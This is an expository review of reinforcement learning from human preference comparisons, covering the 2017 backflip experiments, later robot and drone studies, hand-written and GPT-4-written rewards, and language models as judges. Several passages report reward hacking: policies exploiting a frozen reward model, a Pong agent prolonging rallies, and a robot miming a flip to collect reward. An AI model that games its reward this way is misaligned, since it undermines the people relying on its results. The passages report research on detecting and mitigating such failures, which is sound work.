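Another way to save effort is to get more than one comparison from each decision. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a screen that places similar movements together in a circular chart. The person picks two groups of clips, removes any that don't belong, and says which group is closer to the goal. If the groups have four and six members, the system records six comparisons, enough to include every clip at least once.

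The researchers used this to teach the Hopper a double backflip, one more flip than in 2017, with 1,032 comparisons in 34 minutes. They also taught the Walker to do the splits with 616 comparisons in 40 minutes, and the Half-Cheetah to stand up and sit with 601 comparisons in about 35 minutes. As in 2017, the evidence for these movements is video, and the researchers did the judging.

The double backflip averaged one comparison every two seconds, about twice the speed of the 2017 judge. But a comparison the system derives from a group is less useful than one a person makes individually. Kompatscher and colleagues ran simulated judges on six standard tasks. In one test that allowed each method the same number of comparisons, judges who compared groups suggested by the system got clearly worse results than judges who compared single pairs. Grouping helped because it produced more comparisons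 for the same effort. When the researchers recorded every possible pairing between two groups, 24 in the example above, the robots often got stuck with mediocre behavior.

The double backflip also complicates the *Preference Transformer* result, in which a reward model that scored each moment separately could not teach two flips in one jump from 300 comparisons. Kompatscher's group used three small networks, the same size as the 2017 ones. If these also scored single moments, and if "double backflip" means the same thing in both papers, a simple reward model can teach the move with about a thousand comparisons.

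### From the simulator to a real drone

The flips described so far were all simulated. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) taught a four-rotor drone to fly powerloops, vertical circles in which it turns upside down at the top. They trained the policy in a simulator, and a real 220-gram drone then used it to fly the loops without further training.

A single judge compared 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips and could not decide on 64, which left 1,000 usable answers. Judging and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The judge also chose which saved version of the policy to fly. The researchers then taught the drone a new figure, a vertical figure eight, from human comparisons alone, without writing a reward function for it or changing any settings.

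Like the 2017 team, Merk and colleagues used an insider as judge. This person had written the powerloop's reward function for the comparison runs, so the judge's answers could be checked against the judge's own formula. Leaving out ties, the two agreed on only 60.7% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The researchers think the formula missed qualities such as smoothness and timing. They may be right, but they didn't show the judge the same pairs twice, so some of the disagreement could be inconsistency in the judge's answers. The system also picked some pairs because its reward models' predictions differed, and such pairs are likely to be close calls.

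The researchers flew four policies on a real machine, one trained directly on the written reward and the others on synthetic or human comparisons. All four completed the loop, so the flights don't show that human comparisons were better than the written reward. But they show that a policy trained on human comparisons in a simulator can also work on a real machine, which the 2017 experiments did not test.

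### Newer work on saving answers

Several papers from 2026 use standard tasks to study the cost and quality of the answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares ways of choosing the most informative pairs on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded robot behavior. The researchers used some crowdsourced human answers. They also tried recordings from real robots and counted successful attempts as preferred to failed ones, so no person had to compare them.

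*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes choices between two clips as ambiguous and noisy in practice, and lets people express preferences in a freer form. It also describes PPO as too slow for training on real robots, because the algorithm needs more experience than a physical machine can readily provide.

Programs still often stand in for human judges. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses scripted users with different preferences and adds artificial errors to make their answers more like a person's. A scripted user may be short-sighted, skip a pair or call it a tie. Scripted users make it easy to run many trials, but they test the method only against the kinds of error the researchers thought of.

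*PAWS* (2026), by contrast, recruited ten people who were not authors. Each compared 50 pairs of clips per task, with no option for a tie, giving 500 answers per task. The 2017 backflip had no such outside judging. However, the two *PAWS* tasks, pressing a button and opening a door, came from a standard collection that already had a reward function for each.

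## Measured tests on eight movement tasks with a known reward

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight standard Gym tasks, which provide the measurements that the videos lack. They hid the true reward during training and used it just for scoring. They aimed only to do nearly as well as ordinary RL, with much less information about the goal.

### Human judges, a program and ordinary training

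For each task, the researchers collected 700 comparisons from people, which takes 35 to 58 minutes at the contractors' average pace. In separate runs they used 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic comparisons, made by a program that added up the true reward in each clip and always picked the clip with the higher total. They also trained robots in the ordinary way, on the true reward.

The synthetic comparisons help show why a run failed. If a robot can't learn from a program that never makes a mistake, either a few hundred comparisons contain too little information or the system uses them badly. If it learns from the program but not from people, the problem is in the people's answers.

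In five of the eight tasks, the Hopper, the Half-Cheetah, the Walker, the Swimmer and the four-legged Ant each have to travel. In the sixth, the Reacher has to bring the tip of its arm to a target. The last two tasks are to balance a pole on a cart and to balance two poles joined end to end. The single-pole task serves as a comparison because it is about as complex as the tasks in earlier work on human feedback.

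### Removing hints about the goal

The early endings that the researchers removed could have taught a robot to stay upright even if the reward model had learned nothing. For example, the model might have given every step a reward of 1, regardless of what the robot did. With later rewards multiplied by 0.995 per step, a robot that lasted 1,000 steps would collect about 199, while one that fell after 50 steps would collect about 44. Training would therefore favor staying up, even though no judge had said anything about falling. If the model gave every step −1, training would favor falling as soon as possible.

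Christiano and colleagues replaced the early endings with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of heights and angles. The penalty is part of the hidden true reward, so the robot can learn about it only from the comparisons. This makes the test fairer and harder than the usual version of the task.

Removing the torque penalty made the comparison between the program and the human judges fairer, since people can't see torques. For the Hopper this hardly changes the reward, because the penalty is at most 0.003 per step. But without the penalty the scores don't measure effort, so a robot could score high with violent, wasteful movements. Both changes also mean that the scores shouldn't be compared with results on the unmodified Gym tasks.

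### What the instructions asked for

The preprint of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reproduces the instructions for all eight tasks. The following table summarizes them.

| Task | Which clip to prefer | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | The middle of the robot moves further right; if about equal, it is higher | Contractors |
| Walker | The same as for the Hopper | Contractors |
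| Swimmer | The middle of the body moves right faster | Contractors |
| Half-Cheetah | The robot moves right faster | One of the researchers |
| Ant | The robot stands upright or, failing that, has its middle higher; if both or neither are upright, it moves right faster | Contractors |
| Reacher | The tip of the arm stays closer to the target | One of the researchers |
| Single pole | The pole points roughly upward | Contractors |
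| Two poles | Both poles point roughly upward and the cart is near the center of the track | Contractors |

The Half-Cheetah instructions describe the true reward in words, since without the torque penalty the reward is forward speed. The Hopper instructions are nearly as close to the true reward, but they have a tiebreaker where the formula has a penalty for leaving the permitted range. A judge who carefully followed either set of instructions would nearly always agree with the program.

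Some of the instructions are surprisingly detailed. For the Reacher, an arm that is near the target for part of the clip and far away for the rest is worse than one that stays at an intermediate distance throughout. Adding up plain distances would not produce this ranking, because an arm at distance 0 and then 2 has the same total as one that stays at 1. With squared distances the totals are 4 and 2, so the steady arm is better. The instructions for the two poles contain a similar rule. The published version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes the true rewards as quadratic functions, most of them linear, so the researchers may have been explaining the squares in some of the formulas to people who would never see those formulas.

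The human tests therefore show that people can apply a clear rule to short videos, and that the system can recover the rule from their answers. This was not obvious, since the clips in a pair nearly always start from different states and the contractors didn't know the robots or the algorithm. But because somebody had already turned the goal into a rule, the tests don't show whether people can convey a goal they recognize but can't put into words. Conveying such goals was one reason for using human judges.

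### Nearly as good as the true reward

With 700 human comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well on all eight tasks as robots trained by ordinary RL on the known reward. Christiano and colleagues reported the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores, so "nearly" is their description of those curves.

Training on a learned reward was less stable than training on the true one, and the results varied more from run to run, although the averages were similar. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) found similar instability when they ran a version of the 2017 method on simulated problems such as highway traffic and pandemic lockdowns. It was one of several methods whose results could fluctuate, or even get worse, as more comparisons were added. They explain that a small change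 in the reward function can greatly change how well the trained policy performs.

With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the robots did slightly better on average than robots trained on the true reward. This is surprising because the program that makes the comparisons uses the true reward but reports only which of two totals is larger. One reviewer of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* called the result "highly unexpected", thought the synthetic answers should have done strictly worse, and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

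Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be better shaped, giving more credit to movements that lead up to success. The reward model is fitted to totals for whole clips. If a crouch often comes just before a fast leap in the same clip, the model may give the crouch part of the credit, even though the true reward gives it very little, and the robot then gets a useful signal earlier. Two reward functions can favor the same final behavior while one is much easier to learn from.

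The published version adds two less interesting possible explanations, the relative scale of the rewards and the entropy bonus. If the ordinary RL runs had neither the rescaled rewards nor the bonus, the robots trained on comparisons may have learned better because of these settings. Training on the true reward with the same scaling and bonus would have tested this, but the researchers reported no such run. Until someone separates these effects, the advantage at 1,400 comparisons is weak evidence that learning from comparisons improves on a written reward.

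Another reviewer suspected that people judge something closer to value than to reward, considering how promising a situation looks and not just how good it is at that moment. This could produce useful shaping when people judge, but it can't explain the advantage of the synthetic comparisons, because the program that generates them only adds up rewards that have already occurred.

### How people compared with the program

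Depending on the task, human answers were anywhere from half as efficient as the program's synthetic answers to equally efficient. At half the efficiency, 700 human answers train a robot about as well as 350 synthetic ones. This is a modest loss, given that the program never makes a mistake and can detect differences too small for a person to see.

The researchers discussed possible reasons for such a loss in their Atari experiments, and all of them could apply to the robots too. People make mistakes, and different contractors working on the same run may have different standards. They also answer at an uneven pace, so many of their answers may concern a short period of training in which the robot was doing much the same thing. Similarly, the Hopper's progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule.

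On the Ant task, human answers worked significantly better than synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the instruction that contractors put standing upright before everything else. The true reward also included a bonus for being upright, but it was less useful for training. The contractors therefore produced a higher score by following a rule that differed from the scoring formula, though the researchers had written that rule. A larger upright bonus in the formula might have worked just as well, but nobody reported trying one.

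This evidence is weaker than it looks from the curves, because each human curve comes from a single run, while each synthetic or ordinary RL curve is the average of five. Even if human and synthetic answers were equally good, one human run would land below the average of five synthetic runs about half the time. Chance could therefore explain a result of "half as efficient" on some task, or part of the advantage of human feedback on the Ant task. The number of runs also matters more here than in ordinary RL, because learned rewards make results more variable.

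One of the researchers judged the Half-Cheetah and Reacher tasks because time was short. Outsiders taught the robot on the other six tasks, with one run for each.

It seems safe to conclude that a person can teach these movements in about an hour, since the human runs worked on many of the tasks. It is much less certain exactly how many synthetic answers are equivalent to one human answer.

### Asking questions only at the start

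To find out which parts of the system mattered, Christiano and colleagues changed one part at a time and repeated the robot tasks. They used 700 synthetic comparisons and averaged five runs for each variation.

In one variation, all the questions were asked at the beginning. The resulting reward models did badly. They captured only part of the true reward, and a policy that maximized this part could behave in ways that scored poorly on the full reward.

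The clearest example comes from the same test on Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A player should win points and avoid losing them. When all the questions came at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Leike and colleagues say the system had learned that keeping the ball in play was better than winning or losing a point.

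A beginner at Pong misses most balls, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and few won ones. Comparing them would teach the reward model that missing is bad, but very little about winning. Once the policy could return every ball, it reached situations that were rare in the early clips. By then nobody was comparing new clips, so nothing corrected the reward model.

The Pong reward model failed because it lacked comparisons of skilled play, which didn't exist yet when the program answered the questions. A more careful judge could not have prevented this by answering those early questions better. A shortage of answers doesn't explain the failure either, since the model had 5,000 comparisons to learn from, compared with 5,500 in the full system.

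A more recent experiment shows a similar failure in a reward model that doesn't learn from comparisons. In one test, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze the reward model after an initial training period. On the continuous control tasks, the freeze came when the robot switched from random movement to its learned policy. In one run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model. The predicted reward rose far above anything the robot could achieve, while its true performance collapsed. The failure was this severe in only one run, so the average true performance hardly changed, and the researchers did not find a significant effect. Where the early experience was enough to learn the true reward, the frozen model worked well.

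Freezing a reward model early is therefore risky, though it doesn't always fail. A person teaching by comparison can't safely answer 700 questions at the start and then leave the robot to learn without further feedback.

### Clips, single frames and scores

Another variation replaced the 1.5-second clips with single moments. The robots did much worse, and the researchers concluded that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Each comparison between two clips gives the reward model information about many situations at once.

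Clips probably help people more than the test shows. The program has access to the true reward at every moment, including the robot's speed, but a person can't see speed in a still picture. Speed was the main thing to judge on most of the travelling tasks. Single frames wouldn't have saved people much time either, because even very short clips took them a while to understand.

The researchers also tested whether scores would work better than comparisons. In this version, the program gave the exact total reward of each clip instead of choosing the better of two, and they trained the reward model to predict these totals by minimizing squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though an exact score contains far more information than a choice between two clips.

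Christiano and colleagues think this is because the rewards vary a lot in size. Squared errors give most of the weight to clips with large totals. A 10% error on a clip worth 100 gives a squared error of 100, while predicting 0 for a clip worth 1 misses the entire reward but gives a squared error of only 1. Training may therefore correct small percentage errors for fast robots while doing little to help the model distinguish a slow robot from one that doesn't move, which matters most early in training. A comparison records only which clip is better, and no single answer can have an unlimited effect on the fit.

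On the Atari games, neither scores nor comparisons were consistently better. The researchers had limited the rewards there, so the model effectively predicted only whether a reward was positive or negative. This supports their explanation and suggests that another way of fitting the scores might have reduced the gap on the robot tasks.

The test has an unusual strength as evidence for comparisons, because they did better even though the program's scores were perfectly consistent. The main reason for using comparisons was that people give inconsistent scores. With human scores, the system would have had to cope with that inconsistency as well as the scores' varying size.

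### Choosing questions and averaging reward models

Some of the robot tasks went better with random pairs than with pairs chosen by disagreement. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, stopped choosing pairs by disagreement after finding that it did not improve on random choice and slowed down the updates of the reward model.

There is some evidence that concentrating questions on uncertain cases helps. *RENEW* (2026) describes a system that uses comparisons to learn how an environment works, not what people want. On a sliding-tile puzzle with nine squares, choosing questions this way roughly halved the final error for the same number of answers. However, the system used 100,000 synthetic answers from a judge that never made a mistake, over 140 times as many answers as the 2017 robots used. The paper cites the 2017 experiments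 as evidence that this way of choosing questions saves answers, although the 2017 results were mixed.

The benefit probably depends on the task and on how well the system estimates its uncertainty. For repeating the robot experiments, random pairs are simpler and may work just as well.

Another variation used one reward model instead of three. A single model has nothing to disagree with, so this version also chose its questions at random. It is therefore fairer to compare it with the version that used three models and random questions than with the full system. The last variation dropped the penalty on large weights and relied on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The researchers plotted the results of both variations but drew no conclusions from them in the text.

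These tests may underestimate how much averaging several models and penalizing large weights help when people do the judging. Both make the reward model less sensitive to individual answers, which should help most when some answers are wrong, and the program's answers in these tests were always right.

Errors do worsen results once they are frequent enough. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their own method with a synthetic judge of varying reliability, in a small grid world where the task was to water tomatoes. A slight increase in errors made no difference. Results got worse when the judge's accuracy fell to 75% on pairs it had previously judged correctly 90% of the time.

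### Training a fresh robot on a finished reward model

All the tests so far scored the policy that was trained alongside the reward model. That policy was trained on every version of the model, from the first crude one to the last, so its success doesn't show that the final version alone could teach the task to a robot starting from scratch.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) trained a policy and a reward model together, much as in the 2017 experiments. They then froze the reward model, discarded the policy, and trained a new one on the frozen model's scores. They measured both policies on the true reward.

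Their main test used a Half-Cheetah and 2,000 synthetic comparisons, collected over 50 rounds at an average of 40 per round. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and used each one to train five fresh policies, for a total of 50.

More training between rounds gave better original policies but worse fresh ones. Someone who judged only the original policies would have chosen the setting that produced the least useful reward model.

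McKinney and colleagues think the clips caused this. With 8 million steps, the original policy became good early, so most clips showed a robot that was already running well. The reward model learned a lot about the difference between good and very good running, but little about how to get from flailing to running. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range of skill more evenly. A fresh policy begins by flailing, so it needs reliable scores for bad movements as well as good ones.

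The researchers found another source of trouble in a 20-by-20 grid world, where a narrow gap connected an inside room to an outside area. The true reward was for staying inside. The original policies did this, so the reward model received few clips from outside and sometimes wrongly gave high scores to places there. With a single reward model, some fresh policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and received almost no reward. With the average of five models, every fresh policy did at least as well as its original. Averaging barely changed the performance of the original policies, so testing only those would have made it look unimportant.

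This suggests a use for averaging that the 2017 test could not have detected. Separate networks tend to make different mistakes about unfamiliar situations, so averaging their scores reduces the effect of a wrongly high score from one of them. But McKinney and colleagues showed this only in the grid world, because their Half-Cheetah experiments used a single reward model.

It isn't clear how badly the 2017 reward models would have done on this test. Christiano and colleagues averaged three models, collected a quarter of their comparisons from an untrained policy, and asked for comparisons less often as training went on. These choices should have given their models better information about poor movements. McKinney's group asked for comparisons at a constant rate and used a different learning algorithm. They caution that their tasks had simple rewards, and that remedies that work at this scale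 may not work on larger problems. They also found that in another, smaller grid world, extra training did not make the fresh policies noticeably worse.

The results still matter for the claim that the 2017 method separates learning the goal from learning the behavior. McKinney and colleagues argue that a reward model hasn't really captured the goal if it can't train a new policy. In their view, such a method learns a policy from comparisons and uses the reward model only as an aid. This makes no difference to someone who only wants a robot to perform one movement in the simulator where it trained. But if they later wanted to teach that movement to a larger network or use a better learning algorithm, they might have to collect the comparisons again. Christiano and colleagues did not report training a new Hopper policy on the finished backflip reward, so we don't know whether that would work.

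Later theoretical work explains why checking the reward model's predictions isn't enough to show that the policy will be good. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model's average error on the test data is low enough, the resulting policy can't be far from the best possible one. But an error that looks low may not be low enough, and the resulting policy may be very bad. This is mainly because training changes the robot's behavior, so the policy ends up in situations that were rare in the data. An error in those situations hardly affects the average, but training can push the policy toward it.

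Hatgis-Kessell's group repeated McKinney's test with more encouraging results. Their method starts with a rough reward function written by a person and uses comparisons only to correct it. Fresh policies trained on the corrected rewards did almost as well as possible in simulations of highway traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing for diabetes. With much longer training, the lockdown policy improved further, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. The group therefore recommends training a new policy for about as many steps as the original.

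Their rewards may have held up better because a written formula gives some kind of sensible score in every situation, including those the judge never saw. That advantage exists only when someone can write at least a rough version of the reward.

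## Writing the backflip reward in code

OpenAI's blog post about *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* has a footnote with a reward function for the backflip, which the post's authors wrote in two hours, although the preprint describes it as "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for the team's new behaviors. A Hopper trained on the hand-written reward did flip, but the post's authors found the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip trained on human comparisons.

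### The formula

In words, the function is

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

All of these quantities come from the Hopper's observations and actions. Gym's documentation lists observation 7 as the torso's speed of rotation and observation 5 as its horizontal speed, and the code negates both so that backward counts as positive. Height is measured at the top of the robot. The code calculates motor effort by multiplying the torque at each hinge by that hinge's turning speed, then adding the three products. The effort is positive when the motors push the hinges the way they are already moving and negative when they brake.

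When the Hopper is spinning backward at 5 radians per second, with a height of 1.2, an effort of 2 and a backward speed of 1, the sum in the brackets is 1 + 0.36 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.61. The reward is therefore 5 × 1.61 = 8.05. The table compares this made-up moment with three others.

| Moment | Spin | Height | Effort | Backward speed | Sum in brackets | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping backward in the air | 5 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | 1.61 | 8.05 |
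| Rolling backward on the ground | 5 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 1.34 | 6.70 |
| Jumping straight up | 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 0 | 2.05 | 0 |
| Flipping forward in the air | −5 | 1.2 | 2 | −1 | 1.51 | −7.55 |

Because the formula multiplies its terms, the Hopper gets reward for height and effort only while it is rotating backward. If the terms were added, it could collect reward by standing tall or kicking hard without ever turning over. The Hopper's usual reward discourages large torques, but the effort term here does nearly the opposite, rewarding the violent push that a flip needs.

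No term rewards landing upright. The formula doesn't include the torso's tilt or whether the foot is touching the ground, and rolling backward on the ground earns 83% as much as flipping at the same speed. Spin added up over time is the total angle turned, so the main term in effect counts backward turns. The Hopper probably lands on its foot because the physics then lets it jump straight into the next turn, whereas it has trouble continuing after landing on its head. This might also explain why the flips aren't elegant, since a landing only has to be good enough to allow another jump. A person comparing clips can vote for a clean landing because it looks better.

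According to the footnote, readers can replicate the flip in Gym with this function, but they also need to turn off the rule that ends an episode when the torso tilts. Gymnasium has a setting for this, but the early versions of the Hopper task did not.

### Two hours against one

The footnote shows that people who knew reinforcement learning and the Hopper well could specify a backflip in code in an afternoon at most. It also gives some support to the claim that judging was easier, since the 900 comparisons took less than an hour and produced what the researchers considered a better flip.

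The two times don't measure the same thing, however. The hour covers only the time spent answering comparisons in a successful run. OpenAI doesn't break down the two hours, which may include writing several formulas that failed and waiting to see what the robot learned from each. That seems likely, because the weights 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 don't follow from anything about backflips, so somebody had to find values that worked. If so, the time for the formula includes trial and error, while the time for human feedback leaves it out.

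The judgment of elegance is even weaker evidence, because it came from people who had developed one of the two methods and knew which method had produced each backflip. It is also unclear whether the formula was as good as they could make it. With a third hour, they might have added a term for landing upright. All of this evidence comes from one movement on one robot.

The comparison of times leaves out some advantages of a formula. Anyone can read these few lines, see that they ignore the landing, and change them. Anyone can also reuse the lines without judging any clips, whereas nobody has shown that the reward model from the 900 comparisons could train a new Hopper.

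A test for a successful backflip is fairly easy to write. It checks that the torso has turned through a full circle in the air and that the robot is upright again. But an untrained Hopper would practically never pass this test, so the test alone would give it nothing to learn from. The difficult part is specifying a training reward that gives credit for partly correct movements without rewarding the wrong thing.

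### Flips from rewards written by GPT-4

By 2023, a person could have a language model write the formula. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a goal in plain English and a Python description of the robot and its surroundings. GPT-4 wrote a reward function, and they trained a policy on it with ordinary RL. About 10% of the reward functions at first contained errors, such as references to measurements that didn't exist. Running each function and sending any error messages back to GPT-4 reduced the error rate to almost zero.

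The researchers tried six movements that had no expert-written reward for comparison, three of them on the Hopper. The Hopper moved forward in all 100 attempts, did a front flip in 99% and a backflip in 100%. GPT-4 wrote these rewards zero-shot, meaning it saw no examples of reward functions for other tasks, and it got no human feedback on the flips. People were involved only at the end, when the researchers watched the videos and agreed on which attempts had succeeded.

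The 2017 work reported no such success rate for its backflip. The rate suggests that a trained policy flips reliably, but not that GPT-4 reliably writes a reward that works, because the researchers don't report how many reward functions they tried for each flip. They also didn't compare GPT-4's function with the one OpenAI had published six years earlier.

It is also difficult to see why the code in the paper's appendix would teach a backflip in particular, let alone one that succeeds every time. The function under the backflip heading rewards the speed at which the foot joint turns, which means a flip is happening, according to a comment in the code. It uses the absolute value of the speed, so turning in either direction earns the same reward. It also rewards moving forward, but has no term for the rotation of the torso. It subtracts 100 whenever the top of the robot is lower than 1.25,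 which a Hopper in the middle of a flip could hardly avoid. The paper calls the printed code a sample, so a different function may have trained the robot in the videos, but if this one did, luck played a large part in the flip.

Xie and colleagues used human feedback on two other tasks, making the Ant lie down and stacking one cube on another. The instruction for the Ant didn't specify which way up it should be. A user watched a video of the result and wrote a comment, and GPT-4 revised the code. For example, when the robot stacked the cube but held on to it, the user commented that it should let go. Such a comment identifies both the mistake and the remedy, while a choice between two clips shows only which one the user thinks is better. With good initial code, two rounds of comments raised the success rate on stacking from zero to nearly 100%.

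The method is meant for people who can't program, but the researchers acted as the users themselves. Their second comment on the stacking task asked for a "denser reward", a technical term most people wouldn't use to describe what was wrong with a video.

Others have combined the two approaches more closely. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes several reward functions, people give feedback on videos of the results, and the model uses the feedback to write better ones. The researchers reason that learning from comparisons usually starts from nothing, which wastes human answers. A language model starts with some information about what a backflip is, so people only need to correct it.

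### Harder flips on four legs

A flip is unusually easy to specify for the Hopper, because the robot moves in only two dimensions and its rotation can be described by a single number. Rewards written by language models have done much worse at flips on four-legged robots.

Most of this evidence concerns Eureka, a system from 2023 in which a language model writes 16 reward functions, RL trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best one. The cycle runs five times, producing 80 reward functions in total. Eureka chooses the best one using a separate formula that measures success, which a person has to write.

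In *MimicAgent*, Nayak, Parameswaran and colleagues (2026) used Eureka on a four-legged robot with wheels for feet. They wrote a success formula for each movement. For a side flip, it measured whether the robot turned all the way over in the air and recovered its upright position. They then asked 57 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well videos of the trained robots matched a written description. The raters didn't know which method had trained each robot. Eureka's front flip scored 1.1. So even with a success test written by people, the model didn't produce a reward that taught the front flip.

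Eureka got the best rating of any method, 4.3, for a spinning movement that gradually dies down. According to Nayak and colleagues, it learned stable ways of moving but rarely any that left the ground. Its policies got less than a third as many training updates as those of the researchers' own method, with far fewer simulated robots collecting experience. The researchers argue that more training can't fix a reward that describes the wrong movement, which is true, but they didn't check whether more training would have helped Eureka.

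### A language model as the judge

If a flip is easier to judge than to specify, a language model might be better at judging flips than at specifying them. In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small model, as the judge. It compared pairs of recorded movements and chose from the same four answers as the judges in 2017. The system trained a reward model on these answers and kept retraining it as the robot improved. The paper presents this retraining as a difference from the 2017 method, but that method did the same. A full training run cost about $2.50 to $3.

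The researchers gave GPT-4o mini measurements of the movements as text, because they thought the models available to them understood video too poorly and were too slow and expensive. For walking on flat ground, the measurements included the robot's speed, height and tilt and which feet were touching the ground. The model therefore had to work out from columns of numbers what a person sees at a glance, such as that a robot has gone over backward. Somebody also had to choose which measurements to include and write a prompt with criteria for a good movement. The researchers allowed for more mistakes than in 2017 by assuming that 15% of the answers were random, instead of 10%.

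In the paper, a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, did a backflip, turning a full 360 degrees and landing safely. Robots trained only on a human-written reward reached an average maximum rotation of 49.0 degrees, and those trained with Eureka reached 52.8. According to the abstract, such backflips "remain out of reach for standard LLM-generated or handcrafted rewards".

That conclusion is too broad, even with the word "standard". Jian and colleagues themselves cite earlier researchers who taught a four-legged robot to backflip by dividing the movement into five stages and writing a separate reward for each by hand. This took a lot of expert effort, but it shows that people can specify the movement. In the new experiment, one particular handwritten reward failed, as did the rewards Eureka found in its search.

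The successful robot was still trained partly on the human-written backflip reward, to which the researchers added 50 times the reward learned from GPT-4o mini's answers. To help the robot explore, they also trained it to jump first, started some attempts in mid-air, and made it lighter during training, though they restored its real weight for the test. The other robots had the same help, so the difference in rotation is good evidence that the judge's answers added something the written reward lacked. But nobody tried the answers without the written reward, so the experiment doesn't show that a machine judge can teach a backflip by itself.

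The successful version used a reward model that took the previous few steps into account. With a simpler model that scored each moment separately, as the 2017 one did, the robot turned only 57.2 degrees. With a reward model trained on comparisons from all of training instead of just the latest part, it turned 39.6 degrees. The researchers tested walking and stair climbing on a real Go2, but not the backflip.

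### Writing the movement instead

Nayak and colleagues think that people and language models find it far easier to describe a movement than to write a reward for it. In their system, a language model writes code for where the body and feet should be at each moment of a flip. The code doesn't account for physics, so the result is like a rough animation. RL then trains the robot to follow the animation as closely as its weight and motors allow. The same reward, based on how closely the robot matches the animation, works for every movement.

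The 57 raters scored the resulting front flip and side flip each 3.5 points higher than Eureka's. The model took about three minutes to write each animation. A person using a click-and-drag tool took 4.4 minutes for the front flip, while OpenAI spent two hours writing a formula for a much simpler robot. Neither animation time includes building the tool or the general reward, or the hours of training that followed.

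Flips also exposed a weakness in the general reward. The researchers checked 51 policies trained on movements that a language model had proposed, and 47 matched their descriptions. All four failures involved leaving the ground or rotating on the spot. The reward mostly measured the position of the feet relative to the body, so a robot could stay where it was, move its legs as if it were flipping, and still earn at least 96.5% of the maximum. Some of the animations made this worse by keeping the robot in the air for longer than gravity would allow, so the robot couldn't follow them.

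## Experiments that compare judging with demonstrating

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues show that judging can be enough to teach a movement. They don't show that judging works better than demonstrating or takes less of a person's time, because the researchers trained no robots from demonstrations. Akrour's small tests from 2012 included both methods, and one good expert run taught each task in fewer rounds than comparisons did.

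Several later experiments used both demonstrations and comparisons, mostly to find out how to combine them. The most direct test of which is better would have the same people teach the same task once with demonstrations alone and once with comparisons alone, but none of these experiments did that. The available evidence therefore comes from different tasks, and often from programs used in place of people.

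### Demonstrations and comparisons as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe both kinds of teaching with one formula. A judge chooses between two clips. A demonstrator also makes a choice, but out of all the movements they could have made. In both cases, the probability of a choice is

P(choice) = exp(β × R(choice)) / sum of exp(β × R(option)) over all the options

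where R is the total reward of a movement according to the person's own goal, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a very high β the person always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula from the 2017 method.

To learn from a choice, the system uses the formula in reverse, looking for reward functions that would have made that choice likely. Jeon and his co-authors illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in the way. If a person compares two paths to the goal and rejects the one that crosses the rug, this suggests that crossing the rug is bad. The system learns nothing about the goal from this comparison, because both paths end there. If the person instead demonstrates a path around the rug to the goal, the system also learns that reaching the goal is good,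 since the person could have stopped anywhere else.

The additional information depends on knowing what options the person had. A judge's two options are on the screen, but the researchers have to guess what else a demonstrator could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead the system to a worse reward function. For example, if the system assumes that a person could have produced any sequence of torques, when the person could manage only clumsy hops, it will treat the clumsiness as part of the goal.

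The formula also helps explain why demonstrating is harder than judging. Suppose one excellent movement has a total reward of 3, while 1,000 mediocre ones have a reward of 0. With β = 1, a judge who compares the excellent movement with a mediocre one picks the excellent one 95% of the time. A demonstrator with the same β produces it only 2% of the time, because the demonstrator chooses among all 1,001 movements. At β = 3, the demonstrator succeeds 89% of the time, and the judge is almost never wrong.

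### How much information an answer carries

A choice among N options carries at most log₂(N) bits of information. The limit is one bit for a comparison between two options and almost ten bits for a demonstration chosen from the 1,001 options in the example above.

Mistakes reduce this. If a share e of two-way answers come out the wrong way round at random, each answer carries at most

1 + e × log₂(e) + (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e) bits

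which is about 0.71 bits when 5% of answers are wrong and 0.53 when 10% are. Ibarz and colleagues observed error rates in this range when people compared clips of Atari games. At a 5% error rate, the 900 answers behind the backflip carried at most about 640 bits, roughly as much as a single line of ordinary computer text. At 10%, they carried at most 480. Since the judge took about an hour, this fits the estimate by Ibarz's group that comparisons provide "only a few hundred bits per hour".

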